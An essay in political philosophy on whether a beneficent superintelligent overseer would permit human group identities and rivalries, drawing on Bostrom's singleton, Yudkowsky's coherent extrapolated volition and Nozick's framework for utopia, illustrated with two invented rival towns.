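# Whether a Beneficent Superintelligence Would Leave Room for Human Rivalries and Group Identities

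## What the question asks

Whether a beneficent superintelligence would leave room for human rivalries and group identities is a question in political philosophy about a hypothetical machine. Suppose an artificial mind far more capable than any person came to oversee human affairs and wished people well. People would enter that world with the nations, religions, ethnic groups, football clubs and grudges they have now. Some of these make life worth living for those who have them, some get people killed, and often the same ones do both. The question is what such a mind would do about them, and what would become of them if it did nothing.

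A group identity is a person's sense of belonging to a people, faith, nation, club or similar group, along with the loyalties and practices that come with it. A rivalry is a lasting relation in which one group wants to outdo or defeat another, in anything from sport to war. Most group identities involve partiality, which means caring more about one's own people than about others of equal need or merit. A mind that wishes everyone well is impartial, and much of the difficulty comes from putting it in charge of people who favor their own groups.

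### Superintelligence, overseer, beneficence

A superintelligence is an AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, uses this definition in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on building one for now. The institute says many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building one within a decade.

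The meaning of "superintelligence" has become less clear lately. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the US president signed an order on September 29, 2026 that makes "super intelligence" the executive branch's term for everything it used to call artificial intelligence. That includes the assistant that answers questions about government services on a federal website, which poses no threat to the world's religions. Elon Musk seems to have meant something stronger when he announced on November 22 that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), that there still isn't a car that can drive itself in all conditions. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, from the same month, says that superintelligence remains hypothetical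 and that experts have no agreed threshold for its arrival. The philosophical question doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns a mind that could manage the affairs of the whole species, and Musk did not claim that such a mind exists.

What happens to anybody's religion would depend on a superintelligence's power, not on its intelligence alone. An overseer is a superintelligence with enough power to set the conditions under which all people live. The idea is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine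 that nobody was strong enough to thwart. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will end up under a singleton.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could contain a huge variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine in that position would not need a rule for everything. It might only enforce a few background conditions, so discreetly that people would hardly notice it from day to day. He also gives a reason why a good singleton might want its subjects to differ. In a world of many states, a country with a ruinous economic system loses people to emigration and ground to its competitors, and its citizens can see better models abroad. A world under a single power would lack these correctives unless that power deliberately kept a range of different societies going. This gives a prudential case for variety, separate from the value of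 an identity to the person who has it. It is less clear how far this is also a case for rivalry. Competition is one of the correctives Bostrom describes, but one society can serve as an example to another without trying to beat it.

Overseers could differ greatly in how much of their power they use. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes twelve possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0*. Under a "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. A "protector god" makes people as happy as it can, but it intervenes only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. A "gatekeeper" interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from building another superintelligence. Tegmark also describes a "zookeeper", an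 all-powerful AI that few would call beneficent, which keeps some humans around who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

Beneficent means that the overseer aims at what is good for people. Anyone who asks the question takes this as given, which is a large assumption. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* treats making such a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them as an open problem, one that developers would have to keep solving for as long as the system kept improving. Other developers say they don't want an overseer at all. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future (reported in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

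The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought most discussion of what a friendly AI should want was premature. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) compared it to planning the party after the revolution before there was any prospect of putting up a fight. HeLn still wrote several dozen pages on the subject, because he also held that a project that solves every technical problem can fail at the last step if it has nothing good for the machine to do. That seems right, since a builder has to choose a goal, and "whatever is good for people" doesn't settle whether the good includes their group identities.

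The question also leaves open what "good for people" means. Philosophers usually distinguish three answers: feeling good, getting what one wants, and having things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement that are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys them. These answers soon conflict when applied to groups. A yearly fast in memory of a lost war makes nobody feel good, but the people who keep it very much want to. Decent people disagree about whether it does them good in some further sense, and an overseer would have to take a view on that or find a way to do without one.

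A more fundamental objection comes from an old view of liberty, which holds that a person is unfree whenever somebody else could interfere with him at will, however kindly the other behaves. Someone who accepts this view may conclude that nobody should build an overseer, even a beneficent one. He can still ask what would happen to the world's peoples under one, just as a republican can think some kings were better than others.

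### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. There are at least these:

1. Would a beneficent overseer permit group identities and rivalries?
2. Would people keep them if it did?
3. Would they be worth keeping?

The question has three parts, which are whether a superintelligence would allow rivalries and group identities (permission), whether they would last (persistence), and whether they would be worth having (worth). Answering one does not answer the others. A small language can be permitted and still die out because the children move to the city and speak the larger one. A family feud can last for generations without doing anyone in either family any good. And an overseer might forbid something that really was valuable to those who had it, because it harmed their neighbours too much.

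The worth of an identity gives a beneficent overseer a reason to permit it, since the overseer aims at what is good for people. But it might well permit worthless things too, on the ground that people do better when they choose for themselves, mistakes included. Whether an identity would persist is a less clear guide to its worth. If people dropped an attachment as soon as they were safe, well fed and well informed, that alone would not show whether the attachment was only ever a response to danger and ignorance or whether comfort had made them careless of what matters.

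Permission also comes in degrees. A superintelligence could ban a practice, tolerate it, protect it or fund it. It could also leave a practice alone but remove the conditions that make people want it. So we learn little from the claim that it would "allow" religion unless we also know what else it would do.

### What identities rest on, and what losers lose

Some groups base their identity on factual claims, called founding beliefs here. A religion may depend on whether a revelation happened, and a nation's idea of itself on who attacked whom. A superintelligence might be able to check many of these beliefs, which no human authority has ever been able to do. Governments and churches have claimed to know the truth about each other's founding beliefs, but outsiders could always reply that they were guessing or lying.

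Ethnic groups are based mostly on descent and on shared practices such as language, cooking, marriage and burial. There is less to refute here because practices, unlike stories of common ancestry, can't be false. When such a story matters a great deal to a people, it is a founding belief like any other.

Attachment to a club or game depends little on beliefs about its merits or history. A football supporter may cheerfully admit that the other team is no worse than his own, and that he would support it if he had grown up two streets away, yet remain loyal to his team. Discoveries about the club's early years are also unlikely to weaken his loyalty much.

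Most real groups are mixtures. Some people stop believing in a creed but keep its holidays. Others join a club freely and find thirty years later that leaving would feel like emigrating. So the sorting applies better to the parts of an identity than to whole groups, and an overseer that acted on one part would have to consider the effect on the others.

The most useful way to sort rivalries is by what the loser loses. If people lose their lives, nothing can make up for it afterwards, and a power that could have prevented the killing would need a strong justification for not doing so. Whether lost land can be replaced depends on why people wanted it. An overseer with sufficient technology could give a farmer a better field than the one he lost, but it could not give a believer another birthplace of the prophet.

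Abundance does not make status less scarce. If two nations each want to be first, only one can be, however rich they both become. An overseer might create many different rankings so that everyone leads in something, but this would help only if the two nations cared about different rankings, and they usually care about the same one.

The loser of a match loses the match. He knew that he might, and he can come back next year.

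Rivalries can do harm beyond the loser's losses. Bostrom notes that arms races are costly even when they don't lead to war, so an overseer could have reason to step in before anyone had lost their life or land. Rivalries can also become more or less violent. Crowds at sports matches have rioted, and countries that once fought each other now compete at football instead. An overseer that permitted only mild rivalries would need some idea of how reliably they stay mild.

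### Hill and Vale

An invented case makes the answers easier to compare. Hill and Vale are neighbouring towns of a few thousand people each, separated by a ridge with a shrine on it. The people of Hill believe that a prophet's bones lie under the shrine. The people of Vale believe that he rose bodily to heaven from the spot, leaving no bones. At most one of these beliefs is true. Each town wants to worship at the shrine and to keep the other out. The wish to keep the other town out is an external preference, which is a preference about how other people live or what they receive rather than about one's own life.

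There was a massacre at the shrine two centuries ago. Children in Hill learn that men from Vale murdered forty pilgrims, while children in Vale learn that the forty dead were their own people and the murderers came from Hill. The towns play a football match every autumn. Both are quite unreasonable about it, and some of the songs are about the forty dead.

The towns on that ridge have nearly everything described above. The creeds and the two histories are founding beliefs. Families in each town go back a long way and have their own weddings and bread, which nobody disputes. The team is more or less a free attachment. The stakes include lives, which the massacre took; the shrine, which is irreplaceable land; the status of being the town that was wronged, which only one of them can have; and the match.

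A superintelligence overseeing the two towns could handle their rivalry in different ways. A benevolent dictator in Tegmark's sense might publish a timetable for the shrine and punish anyone who broke it. A protector god would arrange for the man with the rifle to have a flat tyre that morning. A gatekeeper might let the towns fight, as long as neither tried to build a superintelligence to use in the fight. Any of them could probably find out who killed whom, and whether there is anything under the shrine. Would it tell the towns? Would it let Hill go on teaching its version to seven-year-olds? If it did, would those children's grandchildren still care, and would anyone be worse off if they didn't?

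### The main views

The main views differ over which of these questions matters most, and a person can hold several of them together.

Some expect hostile group identities to fade as people understand more. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which a superintelligence would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. One group's hatred of another would presumably not be among those wishes.

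Others would have the overseer set a few framework rules that bind every community, such as a ban on violence and the freedom to leave, and leave the rest to the communities, including what they believe and whom they marry.

Defenders of group belonging think this undervalues what the towns have. They see being a Hill person, who remembers Hill's dead and eats Hill's bread, as part of a good life. An overseer that let this identity fade would, in their view, have failed those people even if it never hurt any of them.

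Others point to football as an example. They think rivalry can continue as a pastime once nobody can lose their life or land to it, and that people will still want to win.

Pessimists doubt that group identities would survive just because a superintelligence permitted them. People have needed their neighbours and fellow believers for help, protection and company, and an overseer might supply all of that better. If it did, Hill and Vale would still have their creeds, their shrine and their pitch, but fewer people would take part each year.

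## The view that understanding would dissolve hostile identities

On this view, much of the hostility between groups comes from ignorance, bad reasoning and impulses that people dislike in themselves, so it would fade in people who understood more. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) turns this idea into instructions for a superintelligence. The machine would work out what Hill and Vale would want if they were wiser, and act on that without waiting for them to become wiser.

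### How coherent extrapolated volition works

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but in a sense he still wants box B, and that is his volition. Giving Fred an empty box because he asked for it doesn't help him much.

The machine would extend the reasoning in Fred's case to everybody and to much harder questions. It would build a model of each person's mind, change the model in certain ways, and use it to predict what the person would then want. One change is to add knowledge. Suppose a Hill man wants Vale people kept out of the shrine because he believes Vale murdered forty pilgrims, when the murderers in fact came from Hill. The machine would add that fact to its model of him. Another change is to simulate the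 person thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Similarly, the towns may be fighting over the shrine partly because nobody has thought very hard about how to share it.

The machine would also make its model of each person more like the person he wishes he were. Yudkowsky now imagines Fred planning to murder a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful model of Fred is horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. This step matters most for hostile identities, because hatred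 can persist whatever facts a person learns. It works on Fred because he already wishes he were less hateful. If a man were proud of his hatred, the machine would have less basis for reducing it in its model of him.

Finally, because people don't form their views alone, the machine has to predict how they would change one another as they "grow up farther together" over years of living and arguing. It could leave out influences that people wouldn't want to have shaped them, which might include the songs about the forty dead in Hill and Vale. People's wishes also determine which of their desires should count, and the machine could replace the whole procedure if their extrapolated wishes favored something else.

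Yudkowsky has terms for several ways a prediction like this can fail. "Spread" is unpredictability, where the predicted wish depends on chance or on details the machine can't compute. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as in a person who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible. A Hill woman who drops her grudge on learning who killed the pilgrims has moved a short distance. If she would share the shrine only after thirty years of theology, that wish is at medium distance. A version of her who can't see why anyone would belong to a town is at long distance.

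The machine acts where volitions cohere, meaning that many people agree strongly, without much muddle or spread, and few disagree strongly. Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to block an action than to start one, especially for very distant selves. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's far-future selves would value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A mistaken command does far more harm than a mistaken warning, because a command pushes everybody into a narrow slice of possible futures, while a warning rules out only a narrow slice and leaves people to choose among the rest. On these rules, a wiser Hill of the far future could stop the present one from burning down Vale's bakery, but would need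 a much stronger case to make anybody eat Vale's bread.

Where people's wishes diverge because they haven't yet made up their minds, the machine should keep the options open and wait. Hill and Vale might merge in a century or stay apart for a thousand years, depending on choices their residents have yet to make, and the machine should not make those choices for them. Humanity as a whole may not want anything in particular. If its volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

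All of this changes only the models of people, and the real people of Hill go on singing. Yudkowsky guessed that it would hurt people if the machine argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. So an overseer that followed CEV could refuse to act on a hatred for generations while people went on feeling it. He expected people to grow up eventually, and he thought the system would turn into something like direct voting once their decisions no longer clashed with their volitions. We have to look to experiments to learn whether contact and knowledge make actual people less hostile.

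### Why hatreds might cancel

People often asked Yudkowsky how the machine would force everyone's volitions to agree. He replied that it wouldn't force them, but that there were reasons to expect agreement. Extrapolation should reduce disagreements that rest on different guesses about facts or on poor solutions to a problem. It should also reduce those that come from impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were, or that we wouldn't want the machine to count.

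He also argued that hatreds cancel out when a machine combines them, because they have different targets. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. Goodwill towards everybody, like that of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, has the same object whoever feels it, so it adds up, like the light waves in a laser.

Hill's wish that Vale should suffer conflicts with Vale's love of itself, but not with Vale's wish that Hill should suffer. A machine could grant both hostile wishes by ruining both towns, so "cancel" isn't quite the right word.

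Suppose that each town has grown to 10,000 people, and that each person gives the flourishing of his own town +3 and the flourishing of the other town −2. Hill gets +30,000 from its own people and −20,000 from Vale's, for a total of +10,000, and Vale gets the same. A machine that added up these scores would therefore promote the flourishing of both towns, even though they loathe each other. This is a simplification of CEV, which also takes account of how settled and consistent people's wishes are.

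Now suppose Hill has 15,000 people and Vale has 5,000. Vale gets +15,000 from its own people and −30,000 from Hill's, so its total is −15,000. The total is negative because Vale has fewer people, not because anyone has become more hostile.

| People in Hill and Vale | Score for own town / other town | Hill's total | Vale's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 10,000 | +3 / −2 | +10,000 | +10,000 |
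| 15,000 and 5,000 | +3 / −2 | +35,000 | −15,000 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | +2 / −3 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| 15,000 and 5,000 | +3 / 0 | +45,000 | +15,000 |

If a town has a share *p* of the population, its total per head is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, which is positive only when *p* is more than two-fifths. When the towns are close in size, both totals are positive only because people love their own town more than they hate the other. If those strengths are reversed, as in the third row, both totals are negative.

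Balance also stops working when there are more than two sides. If a third town of 10,000 is on the same bad terms with Hill and Vale as they are with each other, each town gets +30,000 from its own people and −40,000 from the other two, so all three totals are −10,000. The world has thousands of peoples, but most have no opinion about most of the others, which limits this effect.

Cancelling by itself therefore protects only groups that are fairly evenly matched. Protecting a much smaller group also requires a change in people's wishes. When Hill has 15,000 people, Vale's total returns to zero if 7,500 of them stop caring what happens to Vale, or if 5,000 of them come to wish Vale well, at +1 each. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's point about Gandhi, since each person who gains goodwill raises the total more than one who becomes indifferent. Even so, extrapolation would have to change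 the wishes of a third of the larger town.

Yudkowsky's own rules would protect Vale better than the sum would. Ruining a town would take wide agreement, and he says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The people of Vale would presumably have a strong, clear preference against their own ruin. But two days after writing these rules, he gave them a lesser role. He came to think that people might choose to live under them, but that they might not belong in the machine's starting instructions, because requiring near-unanimity for every change would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct. So it isn't certain that Vale would have this protection when it mattered most.

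Love of one's own group can also harm nobody. Without the hatred, as in the last row of the table, both totals are comfortably positive. The result under CEV is less clear, because the machine looks for agreement across all of humankind, and perhaps 5,000 people care whether Vale's bread survives. Nobody opposes their wish, so it isn't cancelled, but too few people share it to count as agreement. The overseer would most likely leave it to the bakers whether to keep making the bread.

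People everywhere might agree that communities should be able to keep what they love, which would help Vale. A Vale baker and a football supporter on another continent can both want that. But people might instead wish, on reflection, that they had no favourites. Gandhi is an awkward model here because if the people we wish we were love everyone equally, the process that removes Hill's hatred of Vale would also remove Vale's special love of itself. Yudkowsky's list of what he values in humanity includes compassion, shared warmth and togetherness, and juvenile mischief, but not loyalty, although he never meant the list to bind the machine.

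### Why believers on every side might agree to it

It isn't obvious why a devout person would accept any of this. Others had objected to Yudkowsky by asking what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote the AI. His short answer is that they would probably get it wrong, as most programmers would, and cover the solar system in tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then imagines programmers who share all of al-Qaeda's aims but are careful, and afraid that their own errors will ruin the future of Islam.

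These programmers ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. He would ignore them if they told him to study and obey the Qur'an. They need advice good enough to rescue someone who is wrong about nearly everything, and the best way to get him to take it is to point out that he would want them to follow it too.

Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to rely instead on the person he would be if he knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together with humanity. He would never agree to extrapolate only Muslims, so they would tell him to include everyone. Since Muslims were only about a quarter of the world, they would also ask him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to recognize the truth of Islam. The atheist can accept the same instructions, because he expects people who know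 enough to give up religion. Hill and Vale would accept them too, because each expects everyone to learn the truth about the prophet's bones, which Hill believes exist and Vale does not.

So people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about what it will decide, like two litigants who each expect the judge to rule in their favour. Yudkowsky recognizes that they can't all be right. He considers appointing a Last Judge, who would review the predicted outcome before the machine started and could only approve it or stop it. He would advise al-Qaeda's programmers to set up plenty of safeguards, but he doesn't want them to discover that everyone will end up an atheist. He would rather they imagined that Islam would triumph, so that they weren't tempted to interfere.

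The remark is half a joke, but it identifies a real weakness, which is that at least one side agrees only because it expects something false. A litigant who loses can still think he was right, whereas a believer may find that his own better-informed self has given up the faith. Yudkowsky could correctly answer that the better-informed self won't mind, but that is little comfort to the believer who has to agree now.

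In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky restated the proposal that the machine should consider all the positions humanity might settle into after full reflection, and adopt whatever has the most coherent support among them. The economist Robin Hanson replied that a preference for such a procedure is still one person's preference, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under it as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares rather than seizing it. His comparison assumes that nobody has a prior claim to the pie, and someone who believes that God has already allotted it will not find equal shares fair.

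### Hostility that isn't a mistake

The main objection to the view is that some hostile attitudes are values rather than mistakes a superintelligence could correct. Critics of CEV have made the point with opponents of gay marriage, many of whom don't base their opposition on its predicted effects but just don't want gay people to marry. A Hill man might likewise accept that his own ancestors did the killing and that there is nothing under the shrine, and still want Vale people kept out because he can't stand them.

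One reply is that people often hold such a value because they think a god commands it. If there is no such god, or he commands something else, then their value does rest on an error. This is a good reply where the attitude still depends on the religious belief, but a weaker one where the attitude would persist without it, as it has for many people who left a church and still dislike what it taught them to dislike.

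A group can also want a boundary without malice towards the people on the other side. Hill could coherently want its own weddings, feast days and version of the creed while wishing Vale no harm. Extrapolation might then remove the contempt and leave the identity, which is about the best result that defenders of group identities could hope for. It is unclear whether people can keep such boundaries for long without starting to look down on their neighbours.

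Defenders of CEV can also say that extrapolation involves more than added knowledge. Fred's hatred of Steve wasn't a factual error either, and it disappeared because Fred wanted to be better than that. But this assumes that most people are like Fred. Yudkowsky thought they probably were, but in the same sentence called his reasoning worthless because it was only intuition. He worried that perhaps only 20% of people would turn out nice under extrapolation and that the other 80% might vote to shut them out. He still refused to write a list of rights into the machine's starting instructions because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong.

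Even if some of Hill's hatred survives everything, Vale's strong opposition might still block the machine from acting on it. Yudkowsky never asked for unanimity, so critics go too far when they argue that CEV must either impose the majority's wishes or do nothing because a well-informed psychopath shares no values with anybody. But it is hard to decide how much agreement is enough. A handful of people could stop the machine from curing a disease if the threshold is very high, and 99% of humanity could agree to get rid of the other 1% if it is too low. People could later change the threshold through CEV, but the programmers have to set one before CEV can run.

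If someone attracted to this view expects extrapolation to overturn most of Hill's and Vale's deepest convictions but none of his own, he is in much the same position as al-Qaeda's programmers.

### Which better-informed self

Philosophers debated what people would want if they were better informed long before anyone proposed using the answer to direct a machine. Loeb (1995) traces the idea to two intuitions. What is good for a person must have some connection with what moves her, and her motives are a better guide when she has the facts than when she is ignorant or mistaken. Together they suggest that a person's good is what she would want if she were fully informed. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind such theories as a bird's-eye view of one's possible lives, including what it would be like to live them. It is far from clear that anyone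 could take in all those lives in a single view.

Anyone can open both boxes and look, but ways of life may be harder to compare. The philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to these theories in 1994, and *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, applies them to CEV. Sobel holds that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. A life of faith in Hill looks like a good example, because someone who grew up in it can't also find out what it is like to have grown up in Vale.

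A fully informed adviser would therefore have to live the Hill life, forget it, live the Vale life, and then recover the memories of both. Sobel objects that someone who remembers both lives may be unable to tell what each was worth to a person who knew only that life. The process might also drive the adviser mad. His other objections don't depend on amnesia. A person's outlook changes over the years, so she has many idealised selves, who may give conflicting advice. And an adviser who had known near-perfection might see her ordinary self's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

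The post replies that a machine needs only a method that finds out a person's good well enough, not a definition that holds in every case. It suggests a parliament, an idea taken from Bostrom, in which the machine simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade. No member has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia, and the vote settles conflicts between the selves. The post concedes that a parliament doesn't obviously deal with the adviser who thinks the rest of us better off dead. It also notes that the choice of members matters, because if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, a random selection would fill the parliament with insane members.

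The allocation of seats would determine more than sanity. A Hill woman's parliament might include selves who stayed devout, selves who married into Vale, and selves who moved to the capital and never thought about the shrine again. Her "volition" about the shrine would depend on how many seats each kind of self had, and no amount of information about Hill would let the machine work out the right numbers.

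Yudkowsky answered Sobel in the comments. He doubted that having lived a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he didn't want a machine to treat this as a reason to give him heroin. This is sensible about heroin, but the two sides dispute whether belonging to a faith or a people distorts judgment in the same way. A devout woman in Hill thinks her devotion lets her see what the shrine is worth, while an unsympathetic outsider thinks it prevents her from seeing anything else. The machine would have to decide which experiences teach people something and which only bias their judgment, and that decision would largely settle what happens to her faith.

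Yudkowsky suspects that the adviser who thinks ordinary people are better off dead is measuring their lives as a loss from its own position. People do judge gains and losses this way, but the habit makes their preferences inconsistent, so the machine would have to remove it anyway. The adviser could then see that an improvement to an ordinary life is a large gain for the person living it. Another commenter thought the obvious advice would be to raise ordinary people to the adviser's own level. This would save the townspeople, but it might well end the town.

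### Whether reflection brings people together

Even if each person had a single best-informed self, those selves might disagree. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) asks whether idealised advisers could still rank the same options differently and, if so, how to combine their rankings. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that reflection probably wouldn't bring most people to the same moral view, even with superintelligent help.

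Forethought, a research organisation, accepts part of the case that moral views would converge, because much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could resolve many of these disagreements and correct plain mistakes in reasoning.

But present agreement may be a poor guide to what people would think after a great deal of reflection, because they have done so little of it. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they each walk a hundred miles, they probably won't be. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as one of its defining practices until the US government put heavy pressure on it, and in 1890 its president received a revelation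 against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. This was a large change in a religious identity, and it is hard to attribute it to people learning more about marriage.

Forethought doubts that people would converge even if there were a moral truth for them to find. The truth might be strange and unwelcome, for instance that nobody should ever favour his own people. If believing this would move a person to act on it, he has a reason to avoid finding out, and if it wouldn't, he can believe it and carry on as before. If there is no moral truth independent of us, people must decide, as they reflect, how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their original views. The people of Hill and Vale could make all of these choices differently without either group being mistaken.

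Many people wouldn't want open-ended reflection. Forethought expects some to accept only advice that takes a starting point for granted, such as a particular religion or the overriding importance of a certain group of people. Politicians similarly hire advisers to help them carry out their program, not to tell them that it is entirely misguided. A Hill man might ask a superintelligence how best to honour the prophet without ever asking whether the prophet existed.

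A believer who wishes to keep his faith fixed poses a problem for CEV, because Yudkowsky says the machine should extrapolate people only in the ways they wish. Yudkowsky would call the believer muddled if he refused to consider that the shrine might be empty but would be indignant to find it so. But a believer who wouldn't mind and would go on praying isn't muddled. The machine must either leave his creed alone, however false, or override his wish and so stop doing what he wants in any sense he would recognise.

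Something similar applies to partiality. Forethought imagines someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection he could not justify favouring his partner over anybody else, but he will probably buy the present anyway. People can feel the same way about a home town, and an overseer that acted on the conclusions they would reach after such reflection would overrule them on something they care about a great deal.

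Forethought's argument is a weaker objection to CEV as a way to stop violence. Forethought asks whether people would agree on one of the few futures that come close to the best possible, including which kinds of experience are most worth having. Hill and Vale need to agree on far less than that to end the killing. People who would never agree on what makes a good life could easily agree that nobody should be shot at a shrine. Forethought itself expects people with different ideals to agree on the most urgent improvements and disagree later.

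Forethought puts more hope in trade than in agreement. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not littering, and both will think the world has improved. Hill might care most about having the shrine on the day of the prophet's burial, and Vale on the day he rose to heaven. Each could let the other have the day it wants without thinking any better of its neighbour. The trade fails if Hill most wants nobody from Vale ever to enter the shrine.

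## The view that an overseer should set basic rules and let communities choose

If people still disagree about how to live after reflecting on it, an overseer might do better to enforce a few framework rules, such as no violence and freedom to leave, and let each community decide the rest. Hill and Vale would each keep their own creed, wedding customs and version of the massacre. Anyone who disliked both towns could move to a third.

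The best-known version of this idea is *A Framework for Utopia*, the last part of philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick was writing about government rather than AI. He was answering the complaint that nobody would fight for a minimal state, one that does little more than protect people from force and fraud.

### Worlds that people may leave

Nozick starts with a fantasy in which a person can imagine any world he likes and live in it, with whatever inhabitants he chooses. The inhabitants have the same power, so any who don't like his world can imagine a better one and go there, leaving him with whoever stays. Nozick calls a world an association if everyone in it may leave, and an "east-berlin" if some may not. An association is stable if nobody in it can imagine another that he would rather join and thinks would last.

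A stable association can't have a tyrant. If a king exploits everybody else, they would all be better off in the same world without him, so they leave and create that world. The same applies to any group of exploiters, however large. In general, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all do better if they formed their own association, a condition close to what game theorists call the core of a game.

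Associations compete for members. Each will admit a newcomer only if it gains at least as much from him as it gives up to get him. Suppose a baker's work is worth 10 to Hill and 10 to several other towns. If Hill offers him only 6, another town can offer 7 and still gain, and the bidding continues until he gets close to 10. Nozick concludes that people in stable associations receive roughly what they contribute, unless everyone in the association accepts some other principle, such as equal shares. Everyone must accept it because a dissenter would leave.

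Someone could imagine a world full of slaves who want only to serve him and would never leave for another world. Nozick therefore rules out inhabitants who are defined as wanting to stay, and those given a past that the imaginer knows will make them want to stay. For him this was mostly a technical detail, but it matters a great deal for real communities. Parents in Hill give their children a past that they hope will make them want to live in Hill. A superintelligence could do the same far more reliably.

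Nozick doesn't prove that stable associations exist, and he gives a case in which they wouldn't. Suppose a community's total benefit equals the square of its membership. A hundred members then share 10,000, or 100 each, while two hundred share 40,000, or 200 each. Everybody does better in a bigger community, so people keep leaving small ones. Languages work a bit like this, since each new speaker gives all the others one more person to talk to. Free movement could empty a small town even if nobody had wronged its residents.

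He also leaves little room for rivalry within a stable association. He thinks people who all wanted to be first at the same thing wouldn't stay together, and that stable associations would bring together people who have different talents and enjoy one another's. This describes an orchestra well, but the clubs in a football league stay together because they all want to be first at the same thing.

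### Why not design the best society

Nozick's main reason for wanting many communities is that people are very different. He lists several dozen, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Hugh Hefner, Buddha and the reader's parents, and asks what society would be best for all of them. He asks whether it would have marriage, whether it would have one religion, several or none, and whether life there would be secure or offer dangers and chances for heroism. Even if there is an objectively best life for each person, those lives might not all fit into one kind of community. People who share values also weigh them differently, so a range of communities lets more people get close to the balance they want.

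He also argues that even if one society were best for everybody, human beings are too complicated for anyone to work out in advance what it would be like. He thinks it would be better to let people try many communities and leave or change the ones they don't like, so that bad communities lose their members and good ones get copied. He compares this to evolution, with the advantage that people remember discarded arrangements and can try them again when conditions change.

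A superintelligence would weaken one of Nozick's arguments for this view. He doubted that any person or group could plan a society for beings as complicated as themselves, but a superintelligent overseer would be planning for beings much simpler than itself. Nozick also insisted that people must live under an arrangement to test it, and that a computer simulation is not enough. He may still be right, but that is less certain if the simulator understands people better than they understand themselves. The argument from human differences would still hold, because even a perfect designer would design different towns for Wittgenstein and Sinatra if it found that they needed them.

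Nozick divides utopians by what they want from everybody else, which determines whether they could accept such a system. Existential utopians only want their kind of community to be possible, so the framework suits a Vale woman who just wants a place to practise her faith. Missionary utopians hope that everyone will join, but want them to join freely. A Hill preacher who hopes to convert Vale by argument can therefore live with the framework too. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force people to join. A Hill man who wants to impose his creed on Vale will oppose the framework, and Nozick's response is roughly that you can't please everybody.

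The preacher is in a safer position under this view than under coherent extrapolated volition, where the machine acts on what people would want if they were wiser. Even if his hopes for Vale fail, he still has a community that lives as he thinks right.

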